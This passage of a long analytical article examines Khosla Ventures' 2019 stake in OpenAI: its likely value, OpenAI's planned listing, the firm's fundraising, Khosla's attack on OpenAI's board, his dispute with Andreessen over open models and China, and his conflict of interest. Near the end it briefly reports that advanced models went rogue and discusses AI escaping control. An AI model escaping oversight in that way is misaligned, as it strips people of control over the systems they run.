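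When the article appeared in late November 2025, the cap had been removed, but the article used an outdated valuation. At the newer valuation of $500 billion, its method would have given $25 billion. Allowing for dilution, the stake was worth closer to $14 billion. The headline figure was roughly right for that month only because the outdated valuation offset the failure to account for dilution.

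The table recalculates the 2019 stake at both valuations, leaving out the SPV. The multiples compare each value with the $50 million invested.

| OpenAI's valuation | Undiluted, 5% | Half left, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion (March 2025), ignoring the cap | $15 billion, 300 times | $7.5 billion, 150 times |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $62.5 billion, 1,250 times | $31.3 billion, 625 times |

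The bottom right figure, about $31 billion, is the most useful of the four, but it is still a guess. If the firm got only 1% in the conversion, its stake would now be worth about $10.6 billion, a little over 200 times the investment. Even this low estimate is about twice the original $5 billion cap, so the firm has almost certainly gained from the cap's removal if OpenAI's valuation holds and the firm has not sold.

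The SPV adds less. If it invested the full $405 million and has kept its whole stake, that stake has fallen from 0.26% to about 0.19%, which is worth about $2.4 billion at the latest valuation. This is nearly six times the amount invested two years ago, though part of the value belongs to the outside investors.

Some published figures are wrong for simpler reasons. In April, Fortune (2026) described the $50 million bet as "now worth several hundred billion more", which confuses the value of OpenAI with the value of the firm's stake. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, even a $300 billion stake would be 24% of the company, nearly as much as Microsoft has. Deutscher's article gives the correct figure of $1.25 trillion in its headline but $1.25 billion in the text.

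### Paper value, cash and the planned listing

No public record shows how much cash, if any, Khosla Ventures has received from OpenAI. The firm is unlikely to have received a share of profits, because OpenAI has been losing money. Rolfes calculated that OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and did not expect it to generate cash until 2030. For now, an investor can realistically get its money out only by selling shares.

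The $31 billion also assumes that every share is worth what new investors agreed to pay for theirs. New investors often negotiate protections that older shares lack, and a holder selling billions of dollars' worth at once might have to accept a lower price. The valuation is also uncertain. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and by December 1 it had not completed the smaller round. For a 2.5% holder, the difference between those two valuations is $3.75 billion, or 75 times what Khosla Ventures originally invested.

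A stock market listing would give the shares a public price and make them much easier to sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), an AP report in Deccan Chronicle. In a confidential filing, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews a company's draft prospectus, which the company publishes only shortly before selling shares. OpenAI had been aiming to list in late 2026, but Brockman told a conference in November that it expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). EconoTimes gave the date as the first half of 2027.

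As of early December 2026, no public filing is known to give the size of Khosla Ventures' holding. The 2024 regulatory filing covered the SPV, not the shares from 2019. The prospectus may not give the figure either. SEC rules require a company to disclose the holdings of its directors and top executives, and of anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. With 2.4% of the company, Khosla Ventures could be left out unless its shares belong to a smaller class or it sells some in the offering.

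The figure is more likely to come out after the listing. Investment managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares have to report them to the SEC every quarter, and Khosla Ventures would be well over that threshold if it still has a stake close to these estimates. Early investors usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing, so if OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, Khosla Ventures might not be able to sell on the open market until the second half of the year or later.

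## What the investment did for the firm's public profile

The size of Khosla Ventures' stake in OpenAI is not public, but the firm advertises that it invested early. Its home page lists OpenAI first under the heading "Over $1T of value creation", ahead of the food delivery company DoorDash and the launch company Rocket Lab. The first testimonial from a founder is Altman's. He places Khosla in "the tiny subset of investors that add enormous value" and writes that they have had dinner every couple of months for years.

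The firm does not explain the $1 trillion figure. If it is the total value of the companies, OpenAI's latest valuation alone would account for it. The page also describes OpenAI as "the company best positioned to harness AI's exponential advances", which is far more confident than the apology Khosla recalls sending his fund investors.

Journalists often introduce Khosla and his firm through the deal too. The Next Web used "first backer of OpenAI" in a headline and "the first money into OpenAI" in the article, which overlooks earlier donors. Outlook Business called the firm OpenAI's first outside investor, and Lazarus called the deal one of the most lucrative AI bets in venture capital. But *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, a commentary on AI policy from the business school IESE, still describes him by his older reputation, as the founder of Sun Microsystems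 and a prominent venture capitalist.

### Fundraising before and after ChatGPT

Khosla Ventures was raising large funds long before ChatGPT. According to Surf Wiki, Vinod Khosla financed the first two funds himself, and the firm then raised $1 billion for a third fund and $300 million for a separate seed fund for the youngest startups. The table shows the main later totals, excluding funds raised between 2011 and 2023.

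| Date | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | $1.05 billion | Closed |
| Late 2023 | $3.1 billion | Announced |
| 2025 | About $4 billion | Closed, after a reported target of $3.5 billion |
| July 2026 | Up to $5.5 billion | In talks |

The 2026 figure comes from a Bloomberg report that The Next Web relayed. The firm declined to comment, and it appears that nobody had reported the fundraising as closed by early December. The totals overstate the growth somewhat, because the 2011 sum was for a single fund and the later ones cover several. About $2.5 billion of the $5.5 billion would go into an "opportunity" fund for more mature companies, leaving $3 billion for younger ones.

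OpenAI probably explains some of the growth since 2023, but it is hard to say how much. Khosla could already raise a billion dollars on his record at Sun and Juniper. Primack (2011), in *Notes on the Khosla Ventures fundraise*, reported that the 2011 fund was oversubscribed and that more than 90% of the money came from existing fund investors. It filled even though CalPERS, California's public pension fund and once a leading backer, had decided not to invest again. By 2023, the firm also had other successes to show investors, including DoorDash and the payments company Square.

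In early 2024, *New Partners at Khosla Ventures + Vinod Khosla Scraps on X* reported that the firm was adding three partners while many other venture firms were cutting staff (Newcomer, 2024). This is the best evidence that something set Khosla Ventures apart, since a general boom in venture capital can't explain it. The firm's early stake in the company behind ChatGPT might explain the hiring, but so might its other investments.

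By 2026, rival venture firms were raising record sums too. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's firm, raised $6 billion, and Sequoia raised about $7 billion. Menlo Ventures raised a record $3 billion and held a stake worth roughly $14 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor.

Spark Capital is the most useful comparison, because it was the first venture firm to back Anthropic. The Information reported in March 2026 that Spark was seeking about $3 billion, 50% more than two years earlier, or growth of about 22% a year. If Khosla Ventures reaches $5.5 billion, its total will have grown by about 24% a year since late 2023. That would not be unusually fast for a firm with an early stake in a leading AI lab. Measuring what the stake contributed would require a comparison with a similar firm that invested in neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

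Fund investors are also still relying on Khosla himself. In July 2026, after he led a group buying the Seattle Seahawks football team for $9.6 billion, he assured them on a call that he had no plans to run the team.

### The attack on OpenAI's board

Khosla already had a public platform, but the investment let him speak about OpenAI as a part-owner. Around November 20, 2023, three days after the board dismissed Altman, The Information published an opinion piece in which Khosla attacked the directors. It began, "I was the first venture investor in OpenAI."

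Khosla argued that founders who risk everything build the best companies, and that the wrong board can ruin them. He mocked Helen Toner's job title at a Georgetown University research centre as the kind that gives a "false sense of understanding" of how startups work. He also blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophe. He wrote that the directors, by acting on this "religion", could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

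One problem with this argument is that the board gave a different reason. It said Altman had not been consistently candid, a complaint any board might make about a chief executive. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* questioned a similar explanation by the news site Semafor, which had counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to the movement. Those three were not a majority, so they could not have removed Altman by themselves.

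*OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, in Scientific American, was a harsher reply. It named Khosla among the powerful men who had disliked the decision and blamed "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" for defanging a nonprofit. "Conspiracy" goes too far, since nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit and Khosla had no vote. Still, if founders should always prevail over boards, as Khosla implied, he should have objected in 2019 to terms that put OpenAI's board in charge.

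### The argument over open models

Khosla's best-known dispute about AI began on March 2, 2024, days after Musk sued OpenAI. Khosla posted on X that he fully supported Altman and that such lawsuits were "a massive distraction". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source". They were arguing about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run.

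*Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reports that Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He thought AI mattered even more for national security than the atomic bomb had, because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China. In his view, publishing the best American models would hand them to China.

Andreessen took the comparison with the Manhattan Project literally. He wrote that the project had armed guards, security vetting and constant surveillance, while American AI labs had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He said China could bribe the cleaners to plug in USB sticks, and he assumed it was already downloading the labs' research every night. He then called the comparison absurd, because AI "isn't nukes, it's math".

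Andreessen's security argument is the better of the two. Keeping a model's weights secret protects them from China only if China can't steal them. Khosla more or less accepted this, replying that the government should provide cyber protection for all the most advanced AI and require labs to have it. But poor security isn't a good reason to publish, because a thief may fail or get only part of what he wants, whereas publishing gives the model to everyone. Andreessen also offered no evidence for the nightly downloads.

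Two of Andreessen's colleagues had made a broader case for openness. Martin Casado told the Senate in a written statement that academic researchers usually can't afford to build large models, so without open ones they would be shut out of the field. Ramaswamy, in *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*, argued that large technology companies were using their influence over regulation in ways that could make the United States lose its lead. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined the dispute on X, saying that nobody wanted to ban closed AI but some people were "heavily lobbying" to ban or limit open AI.

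Khosla's position was narrower than Andreessen made it sound. In a Bloomberg interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*, he objected only to open-sourcing state-of-the-art models and said he was "still a big fan of open source in almost all other areas". Andreessen called Khosla's efforts "lobbying", but Khosla is on record as arguing in public, in posts and interviews.

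In *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future*, Garfinkle (2024) suggested that both men might have seen the fight as useful branding, though she allowed that they might be sincerely worried. Reilly (2024), writing for the technology news site The Markup, was tired of people invoking the apocalypse to describe "their spiffy chatbots and image generators". His complaint carries less weight now that AI is much more capable.

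### China and "sentient AI"

Khosla's view of China also shapes what he says about AI safety. In May 2023, two months after technology executives and academics called for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI, he told Bloomberg, "We need to win this race." Robison (2023) reported in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* that Khosla told a Fortune conference in December that the risk of sentient AI killing everyone was "not worthy of conversation". He said the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher.

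Vinod Khosla was more careful in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, an essay he wrote for Khosla Ventures around the time of the 2024 US election. He calls a sentient, malevolent AI "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and says people must take it seriously. He wants much more money for safety research and would require features such as off switches once researchers have tested them. But he still considers losing to China a far greater danger, so he opposes slowing AI down and argues for "no regulation before its time".

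Most of the essay is about the benefits. Khosla expects that within 25 years AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. He thinks this could make expertise nearly free but would also widen inequality unless governments act. He therefore supports redistribution, possibly through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

The risks Khosla ranks are connected, though his ranking treats them as separate. If two countries race to build AI that neither knows how to control, each has a reason to cut back on testing, and an American victory does not help if the winning system escapes control. Khosla notes that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants international cooperation for this kind of reason, but answers that treaties are pointless because nobody can verify how a country uses AI. That is a serious difficulty, but a treaty could instead limit the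 training of the largest models, which requires data centres that are hard to hide.

Khosla also argues that there will probably be many AIs and that they are unlikely to all turn on humanity at once. Having many AIs would help only if they failed independently, and AIs trained in similar ways could share the same flaw.

The dismissal of December 2023 is harder to defend now. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which advanced models went rogue. These incidents make loss of control worth discussing, though they don't show that AI will kill everyone or that China is the smaller threat.

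### What he said in 2026

Khosla has kept to the same themes this year. In March, Fortune (2026) described him as a critic of President Trump who agreed with him about AI and China. The magazine also cautioned that American limits on chip exports, meant to deny China technology, may have pushed Chinese companies to build their own. In an interview that month, Khosla predicted that by 2040 AI would have ended much routine work, leaving people free to do what interested them.

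In July the Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open model that topped coding leaderboards within a day. Khosla blamed American immigration policy, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026), presumably because the policy makes it harder for foreign researchers to work in the United States.

Kimi K3 weakened Vinod Khosla's 2024 argument for keeping American models closed, because closing them cannot deny China a technology that its own companies are giving away. The argument still applies to whatever lead the best American models have, but that lead is smaller than it was when he compared AI to the Manhattan Project. Closed American models may also leave developers around the world building on Chinese ones, which he does not want.

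### The conflict of interest

Several of Khosla's positions would benefit OpenAI, in which his firm may hold tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares. OpenAI charges for access to closed models, which is harder when free models of similar quality are available. It also gains from lighter regulation. Altman's return rescued the firm's stake, and Musk's lawsuit threatened OpenAI's plans to go public.

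The objection has grown stronger as the commercial conflict has become more visible. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models by July 2026, and noted that closed labs stood to gain from the scrutiny. The investor Bill Gurley, quoted in Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026), wrote that nearly everyone in the AI economy except those two companies had reason to prefer open models. Newcomer described them as isolated and "cast as self-serving defenders of premium-price AI".

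In Khosla's defence, some of his views are older than the investment. He says in the essay that he wrote about AI and rising inequality in 2014, and that in 2000 he told The New York Times that people would need to redefine what it means to be human. This is good evidence that he did not get his views on jobs and redistribution from OpenAI. But the views that favour OpenAI are those on open models and a race with China, and his documented statements on these come from after 2019, so his earlier writing does little to answer the objection.

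Khosla has also taken positions that don't suit OpenAI. The company reportedly asked its investors not to back five competitors, including Safe Superintelligence, the startup Sutskever founded after leaving. Khosla told Business Insider that he would "absolutely" back startups by former OpenAI employees if the plan was good. This shows some independence, though a venture investor has his own reasons to want such deals. His support for redistribution is stronger evidence of independence, since people as rich as he is would presumably pay for much of it.

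Andreessen's example also shows that owning part of OpenAI doesn't determine an investor's views. He argued for open models even though his firm, as Garfinkle pointed out, had bought OpenAI shares from existing holders. However, a firm that bought later, at a much higher price, had less to gain from each rise in OpenAI's value than one that invested at the 2019 price.

Khosla's conflict of interest means that his confidence shouldn't count for much as evidence, but it doesn't make his arguments wrong. The one about giving advanced models to a hostile government would be worth answering whoever made it. Readers can allow for the conflict when they know about it, and he has often disclosed it. The 2023 opinion piece disclosed the investment in its first line and in the note about the author. The long essay does not appear to mention it, although Khosla names Juniper and Netscape among his past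 investments and cites OpenAI's safety research as a reason for optimism.
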